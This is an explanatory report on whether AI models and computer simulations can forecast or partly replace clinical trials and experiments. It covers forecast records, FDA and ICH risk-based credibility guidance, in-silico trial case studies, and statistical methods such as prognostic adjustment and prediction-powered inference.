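In July 2026 the Danish start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several drug trials that hadn't reported yet. The company simulates patients who meet a trial's entry criteria and gives them a model of the drug. By October six of the trials had results, and Beasley (2026), in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*, reported that five of the forecasts had been correct:

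| Drug | Forecast | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran (muscular dystrophy) | Insignificant benefit | Yes |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | Success | Yes |
| Wainua (heart disease) | Weak benefit | Yes |
| Ziltivekimab (heart disease) | Failure | Yes |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | Yes |
| Pelacarsen (heart disease) | Success | No |

Like the RCT-DUPLICATE forecasts, these six are too few to establish a success rate. Five were right, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 99.6%, so the true rate could be below 50% or close to 100%. If it were 36%, at least five of six forecasts would still be right about one time in forty, and if it were 99.6%, at least one would be wrong about as often. Estimating a success rate of 83% to within 10 points either way would take about 55 forecasts.

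The record also has to be compared with the base rate, the share of such trials that fail. Four of these six drugs disappointed, counting Wainua's weak benefit as a disappointment, so predicting disappointment every time would have been right four times. BioinvestGPT did better by picking both successes, but it named three winners, and choosing three of the six drugs at random would include both successes one time in five.

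Estimates of the share of drugs that move on from Phase 3, the large final trials, vary widely. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* cites an FDA figure of 25% to 30%, while an industry analysis of the decade to 2020 put it at about 58%. A forecaster who always predicts failure has a 42% chance of getting at least five of six predictions right if 70% of drugs fail, but only about a 5% chance if 42% fail.

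A correct forecast deserves more credit when investors didn't expect the result. BioinvestGPT predicted that the del-desiran trial would fail. Novartis's shares fell 11% when it did, so investors hadn't expected it. A long record of forecasts that were right when the market was wrong would be impressive, even if the overall success rate was modest.

The missed prediction concerned pelacarsen, a drug that lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle in the blood that carries cholesterol and is linked to heart disease. *Pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a) but does not reduce major cardiovascular events* (Soundappan, 2026) reports that the drug cut lipoprotein(a) levels by 77.7% without changing the rate of major cardiovascular events. *A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors* (CP24, 2026) adds that researchers found essentially no difference when they looked separately at patients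 with conditions such as diabetes, or at different kinds of heart problem.

The level of lipoprotein(a) was a surrogate outcome, an early or inexpensive measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. The drug changed that level as its designers intended, but the patients didn't benefit. Human experts had made the same mistake, since Fidler (2026) calls the result a surprise in *Novartis, Ionis drug failure spurs questions*. A simulation that includes the experts' theory of a disease will tend to fail when the experts do, and a trial is most valuable in those cases.

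BioinvestGPT's co-founder Bragi Lovetrue told Reuters that "we got the mechanism wrong" because the model had not accounted for inherited differences in the particle's size. This explanation may be right, but almost any failure can be explained plausibly afterwards. The company could test it by publishing a forecast for another drug in pelacarsen's class before that drug's trial results are released.

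In October the company was also predicting failure in four trials with results due by the end of the year: two late-stage trials of Biogen's litifilimab for lupus, and mid-stage trials of Takeda's zasocitinib for Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. If all four predictions are right, its record will be nine out of ten, but always predicting a disappointing result would have scored eight. Diana Gallagher, a Biogen executive, told Reuters that only two biologic drugs have ever won approval for lupus, so an algorithm that learns from past trials may lean towards predicting failure whatever the drug's merits.

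### What makes a record fair

None of these records is ideal, and they fall short in different ways:

| | GPT-4 on survey experiments | Vivalt's economics forecasts | BioinvestGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast made before the result? | No | No | Yes |
| Result absent from training data? | For some experiments | Yes, as far as checks can show | Yes |
| Compared with a simple baseline? | Human forecasters | Yes | No |
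| Size of effect tested? | Yes | Yes | No |
| All forecasts counted? | Yes | All that matched a published result | Not shown |

The first two rows are separate tests. Vivalt ran her forecasts after the results were public, using models that had probably never seen those results and so couldn't remember them. A researcher could still try several prompts and report the best. Vivalt reduces this worry by showing that other prompts gave similar results. Depositing the forecasts before the experiment ends, as the RCT-DUPLICATE team did for the trials it forecast, would remove the worry.

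A forecaster should also decide in advance how the forecast will be scored. A forecast of "weak clinical benefit" could fit a trial that narrowly failed or one that succeeded with a modest effect. A forecast that a drug will lower the rate of heart attacks by 5%, with a range from a 5% rise to a 15% fall, is much easier to score. A doctor can also weigh it against the side effects. A forecaster who gives probabilities can show whether her 90% forecasts come true more often than her 60% ones.

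Counting every forecast matters because successful forecasters are more likely to talk to journalists. Someone predicting trials by coin toss has an 11% chance of getting at least five of six right. If ten start-ups each predicted six trials this way, there would be a 69% chance that at least one would do as well as BioinvestGPT. A public register of forecasts, including failures, would let outsiders correct for this.

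How strictly a model needs to be tested depends on what it is used for. Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, data scientists from technology companies and universities, argue in *From More to Better* (2026) that a model used to screen ideas needn't estimate effects precisely, as long as it reliably separates promising ideas from poor ones. A model that helps decide whether to launch something must accurately estimate the size of the benefits and harms. By these standards, the best language models already look good enough to help economists choose which programmes to test, but there is too little public evidence to judge simulated drug trials.

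However, screening ideas with a model hides the good ones it wrongly rejects. A drug company that drops every candidate its model rejects will find out which of the remaining drugs fail, but never which of the rejected ones would have worked. Chou and colleagues recommend also testing a random sample of the rejected ideas. A website would show some users a button that the model predicted would do badly, and a drug company might have to pay for a trial that its model predicts will fail.

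## What do regulators require before a simulation may replace a trial?

Medical regulators require a company to show that its simulation is accurate enough for a particular decision, rather than in general. For instance, a simulated heart valve might be accurate enough to help engineers choose which of three prototypes to test in the laboratory, but not enough for the company to sell the valve without trying it in patients.

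Most of the guidance published since 2018 sets out the same procedure. The company states the question it wants to answer and the context of use, which is how the model's output will help answer it. It then rates the model risk, the possibility that the output leads to a wrong decision and harms someone. The rating depends on the model's influence (how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence) and on how bad a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more evidence the company needs before regulators will treat the model as credible for that use.

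### Rating the risk

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) illustrates the rating with two invented drugs. Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in its earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home instead. Nothing else would inform that choice, so the model's influence is high. A mistake could leave someone far from help during a dangerous reaction, so the consequences are also serious. Together, these two factors make the model risk high.

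An AI system checks images of every vial of Drug B for the right volume. The FDA rates the consequence of a wrong volume as high because it could lead to dosing errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, so the AI system's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

A company can therefore lower a model's risk rating without improving the model, by basing the decision partly on other evidence. For Drug A, a doctor could examine each participant before anyone goes home. This makes participants safer only if the doctor can spot the model's mistakes. If she has no other way to tell who will have the reaction, she will probably agree with the model nearly every time, and its actual influence will still be high.

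A risk rating also doesn't show what is wrong with a model. Everyone in Drug A's earlier trials was in hospital, where nurses could treat the first signs of a reaction. If the nurses watched some kinds of patient more closely than others, those patients would have had fewer severe reactions, and a model trained on the results might wrongly predict that they would be safe at home. The pneumonia model underestimated the risk to asthmatics for the same reason. A high-risk rating helps only if it leads someone to look for such problems.

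### Which guidance covers which models

| Guidance | What it covers | Does it cover machine learning used alone? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASME V&V 40 (2018) | Physics-based models of medical devices | No | Voluntary standard |
| FDA guidance on device simulation (November 2023) | Physics-based and other mechanistic models | No | Final guidance |
| FDA guidance on AI (January 2025) | AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality | Yes | Draft for comment |
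| ICH M15 (January 2026) | Models of any kind that produce evidence about drugs | Yes | Final guideline |

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote V&V 40 for simulations such as those that calculate the stress on a hip implant. The standard divides credibility into 13 factors, including the accuracy of the calculations, the range of samples in the tests, and how closely the tests resemble the intended use. For each factor, the company chooses how thorough to be. It might compare the simulation with one implant under one load, or with many implants across the full range of sizes and loads. The higher the model risk, the more thorough the company should be. The standard doesn't set how close the simulated and measured stresses have to be.

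The FDA's 2023 guidance builds on V&V 40 and adds options for models that engineers can't fully test on a laboratory bench. Its eight kinds of evidence include comparing the model with individual patients and comparing a simulated population with a real one. The population comparison can mislead if doctors gave the treatment mostly to the sickest patients, as they did at hospital A.

Nexithon Technologies' *The FDA Made Simulation Admissible. The Hard Part Is Whose Simulation Counts* (2026) describes adsilico, a British company that uses generative AI to create synthetic hearts and blood vessels from patients' scans, then runs a physics simulation of an implant inside each one. The guidance covers the physics simulation but not the AI that creates the anatomy, although the result depends on both. If the AI rarely produces narrow or hardened arteries, an implant could fit a thousand synthetic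 patients and still fail in real patients with such arteries.

One likely reason for excluding machine learning is that many of V&V 40's checks rely on equations that a person wrote. An engineer can check whether a model of a hip implant includes the right forces, but a neural network trained on patient records has no list of forces to inspect. As the example of the two hospitals showed, a good score on those records can't establish what an intervention would do.

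### The FDA's seven steps for AI

The FDA's 2025 draft guidance extends the procedure to AI models used for drugs. It doesn't cover drug discovery, where a wrong prediction mostly wastes the company's own money. The first three steps, which the agency took from V&V 40, are to define the question, define the context of use and assess the model risk. The company then writes a plan for showing that the model is credible, carries it out, and documents the results and any departures from the plan. In the seventh step, it decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

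The plan has to describe the model's inputs, design and training data. The FDA may ask for very little of this for a low-risk model, but for everything on its list and more for a high-risk one. It also expects stricter performance criteria for high-risk models, and strongly encourages companies to discuss the plan with it early. If a model isn't good enough, the company can improve it, add other evidence so that less depends on it, or decide not to use it for that purpose.

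The FDA published the document for comment and marked it "not for implementation". Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that leadership turnover at the agency had made it unclear how quickly its AI strategy would advance. The agency's newer documents use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", under an executive order that applies to all federal agencies (FDA, 2026). The new term does not indicate how capable a model is.

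In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly published ten guiding principles for AI, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Digital Twins and Synthetic Data in Medical Device Validation*. The principles are much more general than the draft, but they also call for a clear context of use and checks in proportion to the risk.

### ICH M15

Drug regulators and industry associations from the United States, Europe, Japan and elsewhere agree on common guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). On 29 January 2026 they adopted *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), known as M15. The EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) came into effect on 23 July. The FDA issued its version in June. Its official notice, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), allows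 companies to use a different approach if it satisfies the law.

M15 covers models ranging from equations for how the body absorbs a drug to machine learning. It takes model risk from V&V 40 and adds a separate rating, model impact, which measures how far the company's plan departs from what regulators normally expect. Replacing a study that regulators usually require rates as high impact even if the model risk is low. A high rating is mainly a reason for the company to talk to regulators before it starts.

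The ratings leave room for judgement. The FDA's draft combined a high consequence rating and a low influence rating into a medium risk for Drug B. Under M15, when the two ratings differ, the company may let the more important one determine the model risk if it explains why. The same vial-checking system could therefore be rated high-risk under M15.

### A fixed dose instead of a weight-based one

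ICH's *Example of Assessment Table* (2026) applies M15 to a hypothetical drug for a chronic disease. Patients receive 4 mg per kilogram of body weight by drip every four weeks. The company also wants to offer a fixed dose, which is more practical and removes a calculation that staff can get wrong. Every trial so far has used doses based on weight, and regulators would normally expect a clinical study of the new dose. The company proposes to use a model instead.

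A mid-stage trial of the drug compared doses of 1, 2, 4 and 8 mg/kg, and two large trials confirmed that 4 mg/kg works. The benefit depends on total exposure, which is the concentration of the drug in the blood added up over time. The main side effect, a mild reaction to the infusion such as fever or chills, depends on the peak concentration. This reaction affected 5% of patients at 4 mg/kg and 10% at 8 mg/kg.

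The model predicts both quantities from a patient's dose and weight. ICH doesn't specify the new dose, but suppose it is 280 mg, which is what a 70 kg patient gets now. By the usual scaling rules, the body clears a drug at a rate proportional to weight to the power 0.75, and the volume the drug spreads through is proportional to weight. On a fixed dose, compared with a 70 kg patient, someone who weighs W kilograms would therefore have

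total exposure = (70/W)^0.75 and peak concentration = 70/W.

| Weight | Current dose | Fixed dose | Total exposure | Peak concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kg | 160 mg | 280 mg | 1.52 | 1.75 |
| 70 kg | 280 mg | 280 mg | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 140 kg | 560 mg | 280 mg | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The heaviest patients would get half their current dose. That is probably still enough, because in the mid-stage trial 95% of patients stayed within the effective range at half the usual exposure. The lightest patients' peak concentration would match that of a 7 mg/kg dose, which is within the range the company has tested, though mild reactions would be more common. These figures are for typical patients, but people of the same weight also differ, so the company has to simulate a whole population and look at its extremes.

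The company then fills in the ratings:

| Item | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model influence | Medium | The model predicts the exposures, but trials have shown what those exposures do |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | Medium | Underdosing is unlikely to matter, but few patients have had high exposures, so a rare serious harm is possible |
| Model risk | Medium | Both ratings above are medium |
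| Model impact | High | Regulators would normally expect a clinical study |

ICH's rating of the model's influence is reasonable because the model only has to predict a concentration, not whether the drug works. The trials connect that concentration to the patients' health. A stricter reviewer might still call the influence high, since no patient has had the fixed dose and only the model predicts the exposure it would produce.

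The example also includes pass marks for the simulation. Among heavy patients, a chosen low percentile of total exposure must be no more than Y% below the target range. Among light patients, a chosen high percentile of the peak must be no more than K% above its range. ICH leaves Y, K and the percentiles unspecified "to avoid setting a precedent for other compounds or indications". The company should set them case by case, and more strictly if the model risk is higher.

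These numbers could decide the outcome. For a typical 40 kg patient, the 280 mg dose passes if peaks may be up to 100% above those of a typical trial patient, but it fails if the limit is 50%, and the company would then have to offer light patients a smaller dose. In ICH's example, the model meets every criterion, and the company concludes that its evidence supports the fixed dose without another study.

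The simulation here replaces a study comparing drug concentrations under two dosing schemes, which is much easier to replace than a trial of whether the drug works. The company has also tested different doses, so it needn't rely only on natural differences in exposure between patients, which can be confounded. In some cancers, for example, the sickest patients clear antibody drugs fastest, so low exposure is associated with early death even where a higher dose wouldn't help.

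### The same model, two regulators

Regulators accepted this kind of argument long before M15. In 2016 the FDA changed the dose of the cancer drug nivolumab from 3 mg/kg to a fixed 240 mg every two weeks, based on models of exposure and its effects.

In a later case, European regulators and the FDA disagreed on whether a model was enough to support a new dosing schedule, though both had competent reviewers and long experience with such models. Merck wanted patients to be able to take its cancer drug pembrolizumab as 400 mg every six weeks instead of 200 mg every three. The total amount is the same, but the concentration rises higher after each dose and falls lower before the next. European regulators agreed to the change in 2019, relying mainly on a model. The FDA rejected it in February 2020, then accepted it in April under its accelerated procedure, which can require a company to confirm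 the benefit later. By then the evidence included early results from patients on the new schedule.

### A simulator in place of animals

In-silico trials test a treatment on simulated patients. Their advocates often cite a diabetes simulator, a breast-imaging study and a study of stents for the brain, but none of the three replaced a human trial of efficacy.

The diabetes simulator came closest to replacing an experiment outright. People with type 1 diabetes have to inject insulin, and too much can kill them. An artificial pancreas measures their blood sugar continuously and uses an algorithm to decide how much insulin to pump. Developers used to test such algorithms on animals before trying them on people. In January 2008 the FDA agreed that they could replace the animal tests with a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova. It contains equations for how meals and insulin change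 blood sugar, and 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) who respond differently to both.

The simulator was acceptable partly because animal tests are a poor guide to how an algorithm will cope with the variety of human patients. It only had to be at least as good as animal tests for deciding whether a first human test was safe enough. Those first tests took place in hospital, where staff could step in if the algorithm made a mistake. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues, who developed the simulator, wrote in 2009 that success in simulation doesn't guarantee success in patients. It was useful for ruling out bad algorithms and testing the others in extreme situations.

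This caution was justified because the 2008 version didn't represent well how the body responds to low blood sugar, the most immediate danger of an insulin overdose. The developers improved this in a version released in 2013.

Human trials then measured whether the devices helped. In 2019 Sue Brown and colleagues reported a six-month randomized trial, in 168 patients, of a system based on an algorithm from Virginia. Patients who got the system increased their time in the target blood-sugar range from 61% to 71%, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. The simulator helped researchers reach such a trial sooner, but they still needed to run one.

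Other developers are preparing models for the same stage. *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation* (2026) applies V&V 40 and the FDA's device guidance to a simulated patient on a ventilator. The simulation is meant for preclinical tests of software that weans patients off the machine. For drugs, Nexithon Technologies reports that an FDA rule of September 2026 replaced "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in the regulations and recognized computer models as one acceptable method. The rule applies only to tests done before human trials, and it doesn't change how strong the evidence has to be.

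### Nearly three thousand simulated breasts

In 2018 Aldo Badano and colleagues at the FDA published VICTRE, a simulated comparison of digital mammography, which takes a flat X-ray picture of the breast, and tomosynthesis, which combines pictures from several angles. The team generated 2,986 virtual breasts, put signs of cancer in some of them, simulated both kinds of image and had software look for the cancers. They compared the results with those of a clinical trial in which radiologists had read real women's images.

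The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen breast with cancer as more suspicious than one without. The table shows how much tomosynthesis raised it, with standard errors in brackets:

| Sign of cancer | VICTRE | Clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Masses | +0.090 (0.008) | +0.065 (0.017) |
| Calcifications (specks of calcium) | +0.027 (0.004) | −0.047 (0.032) |

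Both studies found that tomosynthesis helps more with masses than with calcifications, and Badano and colleagues concluded that their results were consistent with the trial's. *Virtual Theranostic Trials* (2026), which proposes similar simulations for radioactive cancer drugs, cites VICTRE as evidence that simulation can reproduce clinically meaningful conclusions.

The agreement looks weaker by the test that RCT-DUPLICATE used for emulations. The standardized difference is 1.3 for masses, which is within the limit of 1.96, but 2.3 for calcifications, which is not. In the simulation, tomosynthesis made calcifications easier to detect, while the trial's best estimate was that it made them harder to detect. That estimate is imprecise and could be due to chance, but a regulator who wanted to know about calcifications could not have relied on VICTRE for the answer.

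VICTRE is promising because physicists understand X-rays well and the question was about images. Whether tomosynthesis saves lives is harder to predict, because that also depends on how fast the extra cancers it finds would have grown and how well doctors treat them. VICTRE did not replace the clinical trial, which had already finished.

### Stents in virtual arteries

A flow diverter is a fine mesh tube that surgeons place in a brain artery across the mouth of an aneurysm, a bulge that may burst. It slows the blood inside the aneurysm so that a clot forms and seals the bulge. In 2021 Ali Sarrami-Foroushani, Alejandro Frangi and colleagues simulated the treatment in 164 virtual patients, using the anatomy of 82 arteries. They counted a treatment as successful if it slowed the blood enough, which happened in 82.9% of cases. Clinical trials had reported success rates of 86.8% and 74.8%.

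The simulated rate falls between the two real rates, but those are 12 points apart, so a simulation could have been far from one of them and still looked reasonable. The simulation also measured blood flow, a surrogate outcome, whereas the trials used scans to see whether the aneurysm had closed. Patients care more about whether they have a stroke, which the treatment itself can cause.

The comparison also tests the device's success rate rather than its effect relative to no treatment, since the clinical studies had no untreated group. This is less of a problem here than for most diseases, because large aneurysms rarely close by themselves, so a closed one is good evidence that the device worked.

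The more useful results were predictions about who would do badly. The simulated treatment worked less well, for example, in patients with high blood pressure and in those with a smaller artery branching off the aneurysm. Ordinary trials have too few such patients to study them properly. If surgeons recorded how these patients fared in future, they could find out whether the simulation had correctly predicted something that wasn't already known.

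### The case for wider use

Implant trials often enrol only a few hundred people, who may not resemble the patients who later receive the device. Nexithon Technologies cites a review of 195 trials of high-risk implants, in which women typically made up a third of participants. A manufacturer could simulate thousands of women with small arteries and discover that its stent is too stiff for them before anyone is hurt. The simulation would need good data on women's arteries, but collecting scans is much easier than recruiting trial participants.

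Supporters of simulation also make an economic argument. Frangi (2025) writes that the rising cost of developing drugs and devices threatens Britain's life sciences industry, which also suffers from slow approvals and a shortage of trials in the National Health Service (NHS). He leads a national centre for the regulation of in-silico methods and has long campaigned for their use. *In-silico drug modelling could save NHS £1.2bn* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a study by the Office of Health Economics that found large potential benefits from a fully funded centre for simulating drugs. A saving of that size depends on the simulations being right, since the NHS would have to pay for any ineffective drug approved because of a wrong one.

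The Academy of Medical Sciences (2025) reports that Britain's medicines regulator wants to set an international standard under which AI and computer models in trials are regulated in proportion to their risk. *Manchester-led team maps path for virtual patients in device regulation* (The Biotech Times, 2026) reports that a consortium led by the University of Manchester published a framework in October 2026 for using simulated patients in decisions about medical devices.

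Few advocates propose to abolish human trials. InSilicoUK, a network that promotes simulation, calls it complementary to laboratory and human evidence. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the same view and points out that the methods are much more mature for some parts of the body than others. *Advancing in Silico Clinical Trials for Regulatory Adoption and Innovation* goes a little further and foresees partial replacement of both animal and human trials. The practical disagreement is about which parts of a trial a simulation could replace, and what evidence that would require.

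### How much evidence is enough?

All of this guidance describes the kinds of evidence a company should provide, but none of it sets how accurate a model has to be. Even supporters of simulation regard this as a problem. *A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients* recommends specific measures for comparing AI-generated patients with real ones, but says nobody has formally established what scores should be good enough for a regulatory decision. It adds that no company has yet tested these proposals in a real submission. The review *Human digital twins in personalized and predictive healthcare* also finds no consensus on how to validate virtual groups of patients.

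In-silico trials are harder to validate because they combine several models. *Assessing the importance of sex and disease-specific anatomy in electrophysiology* lists the parts that may need testing: the device alone, each simulated patient, the simulated population, the device inside the patient, and the statistical formula that turns the output into a medical outcome. Even if a flow diverter passed every laboratory test and every simulated artery matched its scan, the trial would mislead if the formula linking blood flow to strokes were wrong. Pelacarsen failed at this last stage because it lowered lipoprotein(a) as intended but did not prevent heart attacks.

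FDA researchers have worked on how to judge in silico clinical trials. *A risk and credibility framework for in silico clinical trials* (2023) notes that no guidance existed for this and adapts the risk-based approach to such trials. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* (2024), co-written by FDA scientists, proposes building credibility in a hierarchy. Both papers offer a more orderly way to collect evidence, but someone still has to decide when there is enough. *Computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, by Craven, Basciano and colleagues, summarizes a 2024 symposium that the FDA co-sponsored and concludes that challenges remain.

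Regulators have a good reason not to set a single threshold for prediction error, since any one limit would be too strict for some drugs or too lax for others. A 20% error in predicted concentration hardly matters for ICH's hypothetical drug, which worked at half the usual exposure. The same error could be fatal for a blood thinner, where slightly too much causes bleeding and slightly too little allows clots.

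Even without a universal threshold, a company shouldn't be free to choose its own after seeing its results. Under M15, companies are expected to define their technical criteria in advance, which removes the easiest way to cheat. A company can still propose lenient criteria, and reviewers at different agencies can reach different conclusions about them, as they did with pembrolizumab. Publishing the limits that regulators accepted and rejected in real cases would help, even if those decisions didn't bind later ones.

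Regulators are generally less willing to accept simulated patients as they replace more of a real trial. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) ranks their uses from small adjustments to the analysis of a real trial up to trials in which both the patients and their responses are synthetic. Yang works for the drug company AbbVie, which would benefit from looser rules, but argues that a model should need more evidence the more influence it has and the more serious the consequences of a mistake.

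Regulators lack a record of how often credible-looking simulations turn out to be right. RCT-DUPLICATE produced such a record for emulations based on insurance claims. Companies often simulate human trials before running them. If they had to deposit each simulated result with the regulator before the trial ended, the agencies could eventually compare hundreds of forecasts with the actual results and see whether models that met a stricter standard had smaller errors. The limits that ICH left blank could then depend on the past errors of similar models.

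## Can a model replace part of an experiment?

Chou and colleagues could not agree on whether AI-generated evidence can replace a live experiment. A model can still be useful if it replaces only some of the participants, some of the measurements, the control group or years of follow-up. When it replaces participants or measurements, random selection protects the result, and a bad model mostly just saves less than its users hoped. A wrong model can do much more damage when it replaces the control group or the follow-up, because its errors go into the estimated effect.

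### Fewer patients

Suppose a trial of an Alzheimer's drug randomly divides 1,000 patients into two groups and compares their memory scores after a year. By chance, one group may contain more people who were going to decline quickly anyway. The researchers can allow for this with prognostic adjustment. Before the trial, they train a model on past patients to predict how someone would score without the drug. They apply it to what they know about each participant at the start, and after the trial they fit the regression

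outcome = a + b × (got the drug) + c × (predicted outcome).

The estimated effect is b. Its variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the simple comparison, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes within each group. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.75, so a trial of 750 patients is as precise as an ordinary trial of 1,000. With a correlation of 0.3, the trial would still need 910 patients.

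The model can be badly wrong without creating a false effect. Its predictions use only information from before the coin flip, so on average they can't be higher for one group than for the other. If it predicts scores 10 points too high for everyone, a changes and b doesn't. If its predictions are worthless, c comes out close to zero, which leaves the analyst with the simple comparison.

Unlearn, a company that uses AI to predict patients' outcomes, asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to endorse its version of this method. The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) accepted it for the main analysis of trials with continuous outcomes, such as memory scores, because the risk of a false positive doesn't depend on how well the model predicts. But the EMA declined to endorse a procedure for building the model or to say how many fewer patients a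 trial would need.

That caution makes sense, because a company has to choose the size of its trial before it knows the correlation. The correlation may be lower in the trial than in old data, because a complex model may have fit the old data too closely or standard care may have changed since. If the company plans for a correlation of 0.5 and gets 0.3, it will have 750 patients when it needed 910, and may miss a real benefit. The EMA therefore wants companies to measure the correlation on data the model wasn't trained on, and Unlearn's handbook explains how to adjust it downward.

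Four years later, regulators' statisticians still doubted whether trials should shrink at all. At a meeting in May, they said that few companies had submitted such scores, according to minutes published by a federation of statisticians in the drug industry (EFSPI, 2026). They also pointed out that a trial has to be big enough to study side effects and subgroups. Predicting memory scores doesn't help with those. If a drug injures the liver of one patient in 500, a trial that treats 500 patients has a 63% chance of including at least one case, while a trial that treats 375 has a 53% chance.

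The regulators also objected that nobody can interpret a score that combines many measurements. The industry's statisticians replied that a score needn't be interpretable if its only purpose is to make the estimate more precise. This seems right, since the analysis stays valid even if the score is meaningless. The statisticians added that, without such a score, companies shrink trials by admitting fewer kinds of patient or changing the outcome they measure, which can make the result less relevant.

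In practice the savings are usually modest. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* cites a comparison of 50 medical trials in which adjustment typically cut the variance by 13% for continuous outcomes and 5% for yes-or-no ones. Machine learning did no better there than simple regression. The paper's own tests used GPT-5.4 to predict how people would behave in four experiments:

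| Experiment | Variance cut by GPT-5.4's predictions | By a regression on people's data | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ donation | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Green energy | 14% | 14% | 16% |
| Marketing email | 1.1% | 2.9% | Not reported |
| Search ranking | 1.3% | 15.5% | 16.4% |

In the search experiment, the regression used only one fact about each user, the number of conversions (such as purchases) before the experiment began. A language model adds little when a company already has the most useful number in a spreadsheet. According to the paper, it should help more where the information is in free text.

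The protection disappears if the analyst uses the predictions as if they were outcomes. This biased the digital twins' results in the organ-donation and green-energy experiments. Comparing each person's real answer with their twin's answer for the other group gave estimated effects of −28 and −20 percentage points, but the real effects were about +4 and +25.

### Fewer measurements

Sometimes participants are plentiful but measuring their outcomes is expensive, for example because a specialist has to examine every scan. An AI system could read all the scans, but its mistakes would bias the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many predictions with a few real measurements. Their estimate of an average is

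(mean prediction for everyone without a measurement) + (mean of measured minus predicted outcomes, for those with one).

Say a trial has 20,000 patients in each group, and the AI system finds complications in 12% of scans from the drug group and 15% from the placebo group. Specialists check 400 random scans from each group and find that the system's rate is 3 percentage points too low in the drug group and 1 point too low in the placebo group. The corrected rates are 15% and 16%, so the drug's estimated benefit falls from 3 points to 1. If the specialists had checked only the placebo group and applied the same correction to both, the estimated benefit would have stayed at 3 points.

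The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are, but bad predictions can make it noisier. In the organ-donation experiment, where GPT-5.4's predictions correlated at only about 0.13 with people's answers, a correction of this type raised the variance by 36%. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the predictions, down to zero if they are useless.

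*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) calculates how much precision the weighted version adds. When the pool of unmeasured cases is very large, the variance is again multiplied by 1 − ρ². With 400 measurements and a correlation of 0.8, the estimate is as precise as one from 400 / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 1,100 measurements alone. Running the model on another million scans would hardly improve it, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 measurements. A more precise estimate requires more measurements or a better model.

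The checked cases must be a random sample of the cases the estimate is about, or the analyst must know how the two groups differ. If specialists check only scans from patients who came back for a second appointment, they learn how often the system is wrong about those patients, but it may make different mistakes on patients who were too ill to return.

### No control group

In a single-arm study, everyone gets the new treatment. A model trained on earlier patients can predict how these people would have done on the old one, and the analyst subtracts the average prediction from the average result. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out when this works, with an example based on Dutch cancer care.

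Proton beams can treat head and neck tumours with less radiation to nearby organs than ordinary photon beams, but they cost more. Dutch doctors plan both treatments for each patient and offer protons if a model predicts they will lower the risk of swallowing problems by more than 10 percentage points. In the example, which uses synthetic data, 93 patients get protons, and 25% of them have trouble swallowing six months later. A model fitted to 750 photon patients from earlier years predicts that 47% of the 93 would have had trouble swallowing if they had been treated with photons. The estimated benefit is 22 points, with a confidence interval of 13 to 31.

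That interval doesn't allow for the model being wrong. If the model overstates the photon risk by 10 points, the estimated benefit is also 10 points too high. The same mistake would have cancelled out in prognostic adjustment, because it would have affected both groups.

Meijerink and colleagues give five conditions that together make the estimate valid:

- **Transportability:** photon patients with the same recorded characteristics would do as well now as in the earlier years. This fails if doctors have since become better at planning photon treatment, which would make protons look too good.
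- **Ignorability:** there is no unmeasured confounding in the choice between protons and photons. This fails if proton patients more often have cancer in their lymph nodes, which the model doesn't include. Protons would then look worse than they are.
- **Consistency:** each treatment means one thing, so that differences between machines or clinicians don't matter.
- **Positivity:** the earlier data could include every kind of patient who now gets protons.
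- **Correct specification:** the model's equation can represent the true relationship between the characteristics and the risk.

No one can test these conditions fully, because no one can see how the proton patients would have done on photons. But some of the 2018–2019 patients in the example still got photons, and the model predicted their average risk to within about 5 points. This is good evidence that photon care hadn't changed much, but weaker evidence about the proton patients, whom doctors chose because they differed from the rest.

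As a second check, Meijerink and colleagues gave the model the radiation doses from the proton plans. It overestimated the proton patients' risk by 5 points, though with so few patients this could be chance. If it overestimated their photon risk by the same amount, the benefit would be 17 points instead of 22. The error would have to be much larger to account for the whole benefit. A predicted control group is therefore more convincing when the apparent benefit is large. The same checks could not show that a 3-point benefit was real.

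### Less waiting

Even an experiment with a proper control group can take too long. A job-training programme may be meant to raise employment for a decade, but the government funding it wants an answer next year. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed the surrogate index for this problem. The analyst uses older records to learn how employment in the first year or so predicts employment over the following decade. She then runs a short experiment, uses each participant's early employment to predict their long-term employment, and compares the average prediction for the trained group with that for the control group.

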